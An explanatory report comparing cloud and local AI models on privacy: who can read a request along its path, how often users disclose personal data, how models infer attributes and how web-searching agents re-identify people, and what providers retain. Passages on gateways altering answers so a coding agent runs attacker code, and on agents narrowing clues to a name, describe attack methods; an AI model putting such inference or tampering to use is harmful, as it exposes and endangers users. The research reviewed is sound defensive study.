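# Cloud or local AI models: what leaves the device, who can see it, and what it costs to keep it there

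## The path of an AI request and the parties along it

Most AI assistants run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A cloud model runs on servers that someone other than the user controls. A local model is a compact model that runs on hardware the user controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a home server. An ordinary cloud model has to receive a question to answer it, so the question, often with a good deal the user never typed, goes to the provider, the company whose servers run the model. Each further party that could read it along the way adds to the user's exposure, which means information becoming available to someone else, whether or not they use it. A local model can answer with nothing leaving the device, but it has to be far smaller than the best cloud models.

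### One request and what goes into it

Suppose a person receives a blood test result showing a raised HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months. They open an assistant app, ask what the figure means, and request a letter asking their employer for a few mornings off for follow-up appointments.

The person types two sentences, and the app adds the rest of the request. It attaches the lab report, which has a name, date of birth and patient number in the header, and next month's calendar entries, so that the letter can propose dates. It also includes the earlier conversation, in which the person complained about a manager, and the developer's standing instructions to the model. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, separates what users supply in conversation from what a system retrieves on their behalf. The calendar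 entries are retrieved, and the person may not notice that the app sent them.

### From the app to the provider

The app holds the request in readable form because it put the request together. The company behind the app can also read it if the request passes through that company's servers first.

To send the request, the app opens an encrypted session using TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The two ends first agree on secret keys, then encrypt everything that follows. The café's Wi-Fi and the internet provider relay bytes they cannot read. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the protocol to be secure even against an attacker with complete control of the network. The network operators can still record the time, the number of bytes and the addresses of both computers. Often they can also record the name of the service, because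 TLS 1.3 by itself leaves that name unencrypted in its first message. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) defines an extension that hides the name, but notes that the server's address or an unencrypted name lookup can still reveal it.

Data sent over a TLS channel between two endpoints is "only visible to the endpoints", according to a draft of the standard (Rescorla, 2024). The remote endpoint is whichever computer the app opened the session with, and that computer may not belong to the provider.

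Many apps connect to a gateway, a service that passes requests to one or more providers, so that a developer needs only one account and one bill. (Security papers often call it an API router.) *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. The gateway ends the app's TLS session and decrypts the request. It then checks the caller's credential, selects an account with a provider, opens a second TLS session and encrypts the request again. Between the two sessions, the lab report is in the gateway's memory as plain text, as is the answer on its way back. The app cannot verify that the answer it receives is exactly what the provider sent.

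A router here is the software that chooses which model answers a request. It can run on the device, in the gateway or at the provider. A router that chooses by content needs the text, so if it runs on someone else's server, whoever runs that server may also be able to read the request. The user may have little say in the choice. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, notes that the company that controls the interface may also control the routing.

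The last TLS session ends at the provider or at a contractor working for it. Encryption in transit keeps out the parties between the endpoints, but the provider is the intended recipient and has the keys. It also needs the readable text, because an ordinary model computes on the words themselves. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026), which proposes hiding requests among dummy requests, starts from the fact that cloud services require users to send their prompts verbatim. *SpliTEE* (2026), which proposes shielding part of the computation in protected hardware, treats everything that reaches the provider's ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation, as visible to the provider.

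AI providers use contractors that may also handle a request. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), dated July 9, covers the company's programming interface (API) and the business versions of ChatGPT. It lists Cloudflare as the content delivery network, a layer of servers placed close to users, and six suppliers of cloud infrastructure, including Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Cerebras. TaskUs and Accenture moderate content for API customers. OpenAI may share samples with its moderation contractors when its models flag something as breaking its policies. A question about blood sugar is unlikely to be flagged, so the moderators would probably never see it, but the cloud hosts' machines process every request they serve. OpenAI does not use some contractors, such as the data-warehousing firm Snowflake, for API customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does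 not store requests and answers after replying, with stated exceptions. Anthropic also relies on several cloud companies for its commercial products, and according to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, it may by default route that traffic to selected countries in the US, Europe, Asia and Australia.

| Party | The text of the request | Records about the request |
|---|---|---|
| App, and its maker's servers if used | Readable | Account, time, files attached |
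| Wi-Fi owner, internet provider | Encrypted | Time, size, addresses, often the service's name |
| Name-lookup (DNS) service | None | Service's name, time |
| Gateway | Readable while it relays | Account, token counts, provider chosen |
| Router on a server | Readable if it chooses by content | Model chosen |
| Provider | Readable | Account, time, token counts |
| Provider's cloud hosts | Present on their machines, readable to the software there | Server activity |
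| Moderation and support contractors | Readable for flagged samples or support cases | Case details |
| Billing service | None | Account, token counts |

Records of a request can be informative even without its text. Xie and colleagues propose a sealed gateway whose operator cannot read requests. They say the operator still learns the lengths of the request and answer, their timing, the network address, the account and the token counts.

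### How a model reads and writes

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models process and generate, and providers bill by the token. The two typed sentences might come to 40 tokens, and the attachments could bring the request into the thousands.

A model answers a request in two phases, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In the reading phase, or prefill, it processes all the request's tokens in parallel and builds a cache of intermediate results. In the writing phase, or decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. Arithmetic speed limits the reading phase, while memory speed limits the writing phase because each new token requires loading the model's weights and the cache from memory again, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains. A laptop has to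 run both phases itself. Data centres commonly run them on separate machines, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal AI computer, in which case data derived from the lab report passes between machines inside the provider's own network.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and their count is the model's size. The memory a model needs is that count multiplied by the bytes each parameter occupies. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a common precision for a finished model, 14 billion parameters take 28 gigabytes. Rounding the numbers more coarsely, called quantization, greatly reduces the memory needed but loses some accuracy. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested four models in a popular format of roughly 4-bit precision. The 14-billion-parameter model took 9.1 gigabytes, one with 9 billion parameters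 took 5.6, and one with 4 billion took 2.8. Those sizes work out to between 5 and 6 bits per parameter because the format keeps some of the numbers at higher precision. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold any of these three models, though the largest leaves little room to spare.

That laptop cannot hold a frontier model. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives an idea of the scale. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) put its overall performance close to that of the leading closed models of the time. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the laptop's memory.

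Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its layers contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and only a few of them process any one token, 16 out of 896 according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* puts them at 104 billion. Using only these reduces arithmetic and memory traffic, but all the experts must still be stored because the next token may need different ones. Even the active parameters alone would take 52 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

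Small models benefit from the same technique. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Trinity Mini, a model from the start-up Arcee AI with 26 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At 4 bits it would need about 13 gigabytes of memory but would read only about 1.5 gigabytes per token. Reading less data per token allows a model to write faster. On a laptop whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, a model that must read 9.1 gigabytes per token can write at most about 11 tokens a second. To get around the storage limit, *HyPAIC* proposes a design, not used in ordinary laptops, that adds fast flash memory so that a personal machine could run models with trillions of parameters.

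### The same request on a laptop

The person can instead put the same question, with the same attachments, to a local model. Ibrahim and colleagues traced this path through common consumer software. An application such as LM Studio or Ollama passes the text to an inference engine, the program that runs the model. The software parses the request, puts it in the format the model expects and splits it into tokens. The model then reads and writes as before, and the answer appears on the screen. No gateway, provider or contractor is involved, and once the model file is on the disk, the whole process works offline.

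The text remains in memory afterwards, though. Ibrahim and colleagues put a random marker in each test prompt, searched the program's memory once the answer was complete, and found 13 or 14 readable copies of the marker every time. Each stage of processing makes its own copy, and the software releases that memory without wiping it. The application may also save the conversation to disk.

A local model also does not undo earlier exposure or prevent later exposure. The laboratory already has the blood test. If the calendar is stored on a company's servers, that company has the appointments, and the finished letter will go through somebody's email system.

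### Four separate questions

Asking whether an assistant is "private" combines four questions: what is sent, what is stored, what can be inferred and what harm follows. A good answer to one may not settle the others. Zero data retention, for instance, changes what the provider stores but not what the app sends. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that leaks from a model's weights, its current input, its logs and its connected tools each need a different remedy.

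Inference is the easiest of the four to overlook. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes it from memorization, in which a model reproduces text from its training data. Inference uses the request itself to work out facts that nobody wrote down. *PromptGraph* (2026), a method for masking sensitive details before a request is sent, is tested against one attack that tries to recover the hidden values and another that tries to work out sensitive attributes from the remaining text, even if the values stay hidden. If the person deletes their name and the HbA1c figure, diabetes is still easy to guess from the repeated visits to an endocrinology clinic in the calendar and the questions about sugar in the chat.

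Harm depends on who receives the information and on what terms. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. A clinic may properly hold a patient's records and still violate those norms by passing them to an insurer for marketing. In the blood test example, the greatest risk may come from the letter. If the draft mentions the diagnosis and the person sends it without noticing, the employer learns of the diagnosis without any breach along the path. A provider, on the other hand, could store the whole request for years without any harm resulting.

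Research has covered these questions unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or cryptographic protection of chats, while less than 8% dealt with inference, leaks through AI agents, or the piecing together of scattered public facts.

### Who might be looking

Studies of exposure usually start by specifying an adversary, and a defence that works against one can be useless against another. Six adversaries matter for the blood test request.

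The most common assumption is that the provider is curious about users' data. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the standard "honest-but-curious" version, in which the provider answers correctly, because customers would leave if they caught it tampering, but may analyse everything it receives. Researchers make this assumption so that a defence does not depend on the provider's goodwill. It is not a claim about how any particular company behaves.

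A dishonest intermediary can alter traffic as well as read it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) studied gateways that altered answers or stole credentials in transit. An altered answer could change a sentence in someone's letter or, if a programmer's assistant runs commands, make it run an attacker's code.

The network eavesdropper sees only ciphertext and has to rely on side channels, which are observable by-products of a computation, such as message sizes and timing. Rescorla acknowledges that TLS is vulnerable to this kind of analysis and offers padding as a partial remedy.

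A thief takes stored data, either by breaking into a company or by logging in as the user. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 225,000 OpenAI credentials that turned up on dark-web markets. A litigant or the police can get the same data through a legal order. If the person later sued the employer over a dismissal, the employer's lawyers might ask for the conversation that contains both the diagnosis and the complaints about the manager. Short retention helps against both the thief and the lawyers, but it does little about a provider that reads requests as they arrive.

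The sixth adversary has access to the device: a partner who knows the passcode, malware, or another program running under the same user account, such as a browser extension, which is the case Ibrahim and colleagues model. A local model gives no protection against this adversary and may leave more data on the disk. On a laptop the employer owns and manages, a local model would keep the blood test from the provider but leave it on the employer's machine.

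## What people disclose in requests to cloud models

Several research groups have collected real conversations and counted how many contain personal details. They all found such details to be common, but their figures range from about a fifth to more than 70%, largely because they counted different things. These counts don't cover everything a provider could learn, because a model can often infer a person's home town, age or job from text that mentions none of them.

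### Three hundred donated ChatGPT histories

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The participants requested their histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They were paid $5 each for sharing the histories, plus small sums for a survey and other files.

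Half of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Most were men, and nearly two-thirds were under 35. Only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity could join, so light users are missing. The participants had written most of these messages before anyone asked to see them, which is a great advantage over recording people who know they are in a study.

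The analysis covered about 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025, containing 756,000 turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the users' messages, flag each turn that contained personal data and copy out the relevant words. They used the GDPR's definition of personal data, which covers names, contact details and facts such as a person's age or finances, and puts more sensitive matters, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, in a separate category.

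GPT-4o found personal data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Health was the most common topic, at about a tenth of conversations, and 51% of those contained personal data. The rate was also above 50% for job searches and for drafting emails, where the user often has to name the people involved. The blood test request is part health question and part letter, so it combines two of the subjects in which people most often disclose personal data. People also disclosed it more often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion (over 35% of turns) than when they used it as an adviser or assistant (18% to 20%).

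The paper reports that locations, family and friends, health, business or project information, and personal views each appear in 10% to 13% of turns. Those shares add up to nearly 60%, but the overall rate is 22%. Both figures can be right only if the average turn with personal data contained almost three of the five types. The percentages may instead be shares of the turns with personal data.

Early on, 60% to 70% of participants revealed something personal to ChatGPT. The share passed 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the range of details widened too. But a person counts towards that share after a single disclosure, so it would rise if people chatted more, even if they were no more open in any one message. Participants also brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over the same period. Providers were probably receiving more personal data from each user by 2025, but it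 is less clear that users had become more trusting.

### Names in translations and keys in code

An earlier study, *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), looked at the tasks in which people disclose personal details. It used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's creators gave users free access to the models in return for permission to publish what they wrote. The researchers drew 5,000 English conversations, at most one per network address. After reading 300 conversations, they listed 21 tasks, such as translation and code editing. They also listed 11 sensitive topics, including health care, finances, sex, and job or visa applications. They then used GPT-4 to sort the sample and a commercial Microsoft detector to search it for personal identifiers.

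Identifiers appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People paste in whole documents, so even tasks that don't sound personal can disclose personal details. One user submitted a source file whose header contained an engineer's name and company email address. Another pasted a chatbot's code with its access token still in it, which would let anyone who read the request take over the bot.

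Across the whole sample, the detector flagged something in more than 70% of requests, even though identifiers had already been removed from WildChat once. Some flags were wrong, because the detector mistook code fragments such as "object.id" for web addresses and could not tell whether the names in a story belonged to real people. It also missed a good deal, such as one person's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing, which contained no identifier. Almost 15% of requests touched on a sensitive topic of this kind, which software that looks for names and numbers would miss.

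WildChat is also a biased sample. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used it to hide their activity from OpenAI, which would inflate the number of erotic stories and attempts to get round the models' rules. Other users may have disclosed less because they knew strangers would read their chats.

### Health details

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined health disclosures in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. The conversations were donated by 1,057 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through the crowdwork site Clickworker. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on their own computers, the researchers found personal health information in 21% of the conversations.

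Much of the health information was only mildly sensitive. In about 40% of the conversations that contained any, the main disclosure was an age, sex or occupation that the user gave as background to a health question, and in another quarter it was diet, exercise, sleep or something similar. Symptoms accounted for 16%. Just under 9% included the name of a particular hospital, clinic or doctor, and 8% revealed a stigmatized condition, such as mental illness, a sexually transmitted infection or drug use. Patient numbers and similar clinical identifiers appeared in only 632 conversations, or less than 2%. The model classified each conversation by its riskiest disclosure, so the blood test request would fall in this last group because of the patient number on the lab report.

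The count could have missed reports uploaded as files, because the researchers analysed only the messages that users had written. Before the analysis, they had also used software to replace names and places in the donated data with placeholders, so the figures for named clinics and doctors are hard to interpret.

### Why the percentages differ

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used donations from the same volunteers and reported that 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information of some kind. Karnam and colleagues found 22% of turns, but the two studies gave their labelling models different instructions. Zaman and Garimella told their model, when sorting messages into categories, to assume that whatever a user asks about concerns that user unless they clearly say otherwise. Under that rule, a nurse who asks what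 a raised HbA1c means is counted as disclosing a health problem of their own.

| Study | Conversations | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 regular ChatGPT users, US and Europe | Turn; conversation | Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 22%; 35% |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 from a free public chatbot | Request | Anything an identifier detector flags | Over 70% |
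| Zaman and Garimella | ChatGPT users in four countries | Message | Any of 20 kinds of personal information | 34.5% |
| Zaman and Hoque | The same volunteers | Conversation | Health details, including an age given as background | 21% |

The two studies of the same volunteers show how much the definition of health information matters. Zaman and Garimella classified about 5% of the messages containing personal information as being about physical or mental health, or less than 2% of all messages. Zaman and Hoque found health information in 21% of conversations. Both figures can be right, because one revealing message is enough to mark a whole conversation and Zaman and Hoque's broader definition includes exercise routines and sleep.

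Errors by the labelling models add further doubt. Karnam and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human readers on 50 conversations, and the personal data labels were correct 79% of the time. If 21% of turns received the wrong yes-or-no label, the true disclosure rate could be anywhere from almost nothing, if every error was a false alarm, to 43%, if every error was a miss. The errors probably ran in both directions and partly cancelled out, but the 22% is a rough estimate. Zaman and Hoque report a better result, 94% on 200 conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues measured 87% for their sensitive topics, but they checked only the requests that GPT-4 had put under a topic, so they could not count misses.

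People who donate their chats are also unusual, because they are willing to sell their history for a few dollars. Someone with a lot to hide may refuse or delete the most revealing parts first. The Clickworker volunteers were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than the populations of their countries. Heavy users also dominate any count that pools everyone's messages. In WildChat, writing stories was the most common task, but requests for explanations overtook it when the researchers limited the sample to one conversation per address.

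These percentages therefore cannot be ranked against each other, and none estimates the rate for all users. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the same labelling method applies throughout. For example, health conversations contain more personal data than average, and pasted documents contain other people's names.

### Work material and files that nobody typed

There is less evidence about confidential work. Business or project information was one of the five largest types of disclosure in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, and job and education details made up a quarter of the personal information that Zaman and Garimella found. Nearly 2% of their flagged messages contained account credentials. Mireshghallah and colleagues saw users paste private business emails word for word. But these conversations come from volunteers' own histories or from a free public website. They largely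 exclude the accounts that companies buy for their staff, where much of the confidential work presumably goes.

Chat histories also provide little information about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by opening files and running commands. An agent that runs on a cloud model has to send the provider whatever the model needs to choose the next step. *SlotGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for such traffic, reports that the traffic can include file contents, command output and lists of running programs. These may contain email addresses, computer names, passwords, database credentials and folder paths with a client's name in them, even if the user typed only "find out why the report fails to load".

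Disclosure can be indirect. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined add-ons that teach agents new tasks. Some of these add-ons print an access token among the diagnostic messages that programmers often have their software print while it runs. On an ordinary computer the token would appear on the screen, but an agent framework captures everything the program prints and places it in the model's context, the text the model works from. If the model runs in the cloud, the token goes to the provider with the next request. API keys were the most common type of credential affected, at about 30%.

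*AgBench* (2026) measured how much sensitive material reached cloud agents in a set of test tasks. The researchers found 527 sensitive items in the task instructions and files, including personal records, passwords and confidential business information, and checked which ones appeared in the cloud agents' input. When a cloud agent directed the work and a local agent assisted, the local agent's help lowered the share of items reaching the cloud by only 5 to 9 percentage points, because the cloud agent still received files and reports. When the local agent worked first and called for help only if necessary, 13% or 22% of the items reached the cloud, depending on the machine, with one task running at a time. The researchers chose the tasks and files, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for real office work.

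ChatGPT's memory feature is another source of text that the user did not type. It saves facts from one conversation for use in later ones. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 saved entries and found that 41% contained health information. Fewer than 5% of the entries came from an explicit request such as "remember this". A symptom that someone mentioned once could therefore accompany an unrelated question months later. OpenAI has since changed how the feature works, so the percentages describe an older version.

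### Working out what nobody wrote

People can hold back a detail only if they realize that it reveals something, and many do not. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) had 41 people, mostly university students and staff, talk to a chatbot about a pet, their graduation or their morning routine. Afterwards, 76% showed a poor grasp of basic privacy risks. The questionnaire covered recognition by writing style and profiling by personality as well as identifiers. Participants who knew the risks did not consistently protect themselves. This may not have been carelessness, since the researchers had assured everyone that the conversations would stay on local machines.

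Models train on a large part of the internet, where they pick up many associations between words and particular places, jobs and generations. They can use these associations to infer facts about a writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, without naming a city. GPT-4 identified the term as a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne and correctly placed the writer there.

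Researchers tested nine models on the comments of 520 Reddit users. They put each user's comments into a fixed prompt that asked for the three best guesses at each of eight attributes, including location, age, sex, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, 86% for location, 78% for age and 72% for occupation. Using it cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers.

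An answer counted as right if it matched the researchers' own, which they had worked out by reading the same profiles. They could also see which forum each comment came from, and could search the web for the harder cases. They scored only the attributes they were fairly sure of. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could find nearly everything a careful reader could, but it doesn't measure how much an average person's writing gives away.

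The researchers then ran the comments through commercial software that removed places, ages, dates, organizations and numbers. GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly about 55% of the time. Accuracy fell most, by 41 percentage points, on facts that the writers had stated outright, and by only 8 points on the hardest cases, which already depended on indirect clues. *Beyond PII* (2025) found the same weakness in tools that highlight names and cities for users to delete, because a distinctive landmark can also reveal the city.

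More recent work has studied chatbot conversations instead of Reddit posts and checked guesses against more reliable answers. Zaman and Garimella knew the age, gender and country of their 1,057 donors from a survey. They removed messages that a filter had flagged as containing self-descriptions, then asked the same Llama model to guess the three attributes from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly adds others to it. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the person's history.

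Some of these inferences were easy, such as placing people who wrote in Portuguese in Brazil. But the model misidentified about half of the women as men, often because they had asked about software or finance. It correctly placed only 53% of the Pakistani users and often took fluent English as a sign of living in the United States. It never recognized that a user was over 45. People who fit the model's stereotypes lose privacy. The model may also create false profiles of people who don't fit them, and these could cause harm if an advertiser or insurer relied on them.

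A single conversation can also be enough to reveal personal details. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had a Claude model play each person in a chat about how they were feeling, with instructions to speak briefly and treat personal information as private. Another model then read the chats and tried to reconstruct the profiles. It could recover 33% to 41% of the 21 attributes, and its first guess was right in 76.5% of the cases where it made one. All but one of the chats revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Longer chats did not reveal markedly more. However, a model playing a person may reveal more or less than a real person would.

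### From a profile to a name

A few ordinary attributes can single a person out. Staab and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate that the combination of location, gender and date of birth is unique for half of the American population. Finding the person's name still requires matching those attributes to a public record, which used to take skill and patience. AI agents that can search the web now do much of this matching.

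In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their ChatGPT conversations. They had a model pick out 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916 sessions, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave the result to an agent with web access. The agent named one person correctly. It started with a rough location and an affiliation, which fit a large group of people. It narrowed the group using the person's role and research topic, then used remarks about publications to reduce it to a few candidates. Events mentioned in the chats matched the published career of only one of them. Most of the other conversations led no further than a broad group.

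One identification is weak evidence of how often this would succeed. The logs came from the researchers' own circle of no more than 12 users, and academics leave an unusually detailed public trail. The same method identified six scientists from a set of redacted interviews about their use of AI, and ten people from 40 old web search histories that the researchers had chosen for their recurring clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) also identified participants in those interviews, as well as pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News. Identification works on some people who write a lot and have a public profile, but nobody has established how often it works on ordinary chatbot users.

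### The blood test request without a name

The person in the example could delete their name, date of birth and patient number from the lab report before sending it. This does little to hide them from the provider if the account is in their own name. It helps more against someone who sees the text without the account records, such as a researcher with a redacted data set or a thief who has copied only the conversations.

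Such a reader could start with the unit of the HbA1c result, which suggests the country because American laboratories usually report a percentage and British ones use millimoles per mole. The clinic in the calendar narrows this down to a town. A weekly school pick-up suggests a parent and a likely age range, and the complaints about the manager reveal the line of work and perhaps the department. A public staff page might then reduce the candidates to a handful. If the reader identifies the person, they can link everything else in the request to that name, including the diabetes and the opinion of the manager.

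A colleague could identify the person without an agent or a web search. The request lists the mornings the person wants to be away, and anyone in the same office can see whose desk is empty then.

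## What providers store and who can obtain it

Once a provider has answered the blood test request, it can delete the request, store it, use it to train later models or let an employee read it. Companies make separate promises about each of these. A provider may promise not to train on a customer's requests but still store them for a month, and it may or may not let its staff read them. The terms also differ between consumer apps, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the API, which developers pay to use in their own software. If the person in the example used another company's assistant, the API terms would govern what the provider kept, but the app's maker and any gateway in between could keep their own records.

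### Consumer chats

On its consumer plans, Anthropic keeps a conversation until the user deletes it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's history at once and from the company's storage systems within 30 days. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep the text in its training pipelines, in de-identified form, for up to five years. This covers chats started after the user turns the setting on and older chats that the user resumes, so adding one line to last year's conversation about a diagnosis could make that conversation available for training.

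Turning the setting off stops Anthropic from using the person's old and new chats in future training, but it does not remove chats from training runs already under way or from finished models.

Anthropic keeps some chats longer, regardless of the user's choice about training. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven. If the user rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years.

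ChatGPT users can opt out of having OpenAI train future models on their chats, a company representative told the New York Times in a December 2025 article, which OpenAI reproduces in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. OpenAI retains tens of billions of chat logs in the ordinary course of business, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

### When a person reads the chat

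OpenAI uses software to scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of dangerous behaviour and passes the suspect ones to human reviewers. If a reviewer sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI reports the user to the police, according to the Washington Post investigation *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). The company would not tell the newspaper how often it has done so.

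In one such case, OpenAI alerted the FBI to a Florida man who, according to the police, had spent months telling ChatGPT how he would attack and kill his former girlfriend. Local police found that he was also sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. In another case, OpenAI banned the account of the person later accused of a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the Canadian authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and victims' families sued. OpenAI has since said it will be more proactive about flagging conversations to the authorities, so its staff will presumably read more of them, including some false alarms.

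OpenAI says the outside moderators who receive samples of flagged material keep them only during the review and process them only to assist with it.

OpenAI announced a different long-term plan for ChatGPT in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (November 2025). It was developing client-side encryption, which encrypts messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI can't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team of reviewers would see only the most serious cases. An ordinary model needs readable text to produce an answer, so this encryption would protect stored history more easily than a request the model is working on.

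### What the API keeps

OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in, but it does store that data. Abuse monitoring logs can contain requests, answers and the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. It also stores application state, the data a feature needs to work, for a period that varies by feature.

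If a letter-writing app uses OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for getting answers from its models, with the default settings, the blood test request may stay in OpenAI's abuse logs for up to 30 days. OpenAI also stores the response data as application state for at least 30 days. If the app uploads the lab report as a separate file, OpenAI keeps it until the developer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the developer has set. For speech transcription, OpenAI lists no storage in abuse logs or as application state.

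Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API requests and answers within 30 days unless the law, a flag or a feature such as file storage requires keeping them longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, written for developers, goes further and says the company does not retain conversation content by default, except with its most capable models. Both statements can be true if "within 30 days" often means immediately, but a customer with legal duties would want the contract to settle the question.

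On a company account, the employer may be the more important reader. Organizations can use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. These include transcripts from the agent products Cowork and Claude Code, even for sessions on an employee's own machine. Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years unless the organization sets another period. If the person with the blood test asked Cowork for help at work, the transcript could still be stored after they left the job.

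| Service | Usual storage | Training | Reasons for longer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | If the user allows it | Training data, up to 5 years; feedback, 5 years; flagged chats, up to 2 years |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Only with express permission | Flagged content, up to 2 years; stored files, until deletion or expiry |
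| OpenAI API | Abuse logs up to 30 days, plus application state | Only if the customer opts in | Legal duties; protection from harm; stored files, until deletion or expiry |

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

A business can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for zero data retention, but each company decides which customers qualify, and neither offers it on its ordinary consumer plans. When a customer qualifies, OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of its abuse logs and ignores any instruction to store a response.

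Features that need storage still store data, even for customers with zero data retention. For instance, these customers can still have Claude run code on Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic treats the request as a choice to step outside the arrangement and may keep the resulting data for up to 30 days. If a request uses another company's tool, that company's rules apply to whatever the tool receives. OpenAI may also keep the cache that a model builds while reading a request, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it.

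Providers can also keep data despite a zero data retention agreement if an automated system flags it. OpenAI scans incoming images and files for child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report, and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can check it. Anthropic may keep any flagged session for up to two years, even under zero data retention. The protection a customer gets therefore depends partly on how often the classifiers flag content by mistake.

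Sensitive records can also be protected without immediate deletion. For organizations that handle health information under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, Anthropic recommends a separate arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and says they do not also need zero data retention. A hospital could send the blood test under those terms, but the patient could not get the same terms when asking the same question through a consumer plan.

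### The 2026 dispute over the strongest models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models. It began requiring 30 days of storage for Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and for Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied the rule even to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though Amazon and Google kept the data stored through their own services. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their chats, but businesses did. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that using one of the new models would void a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic.

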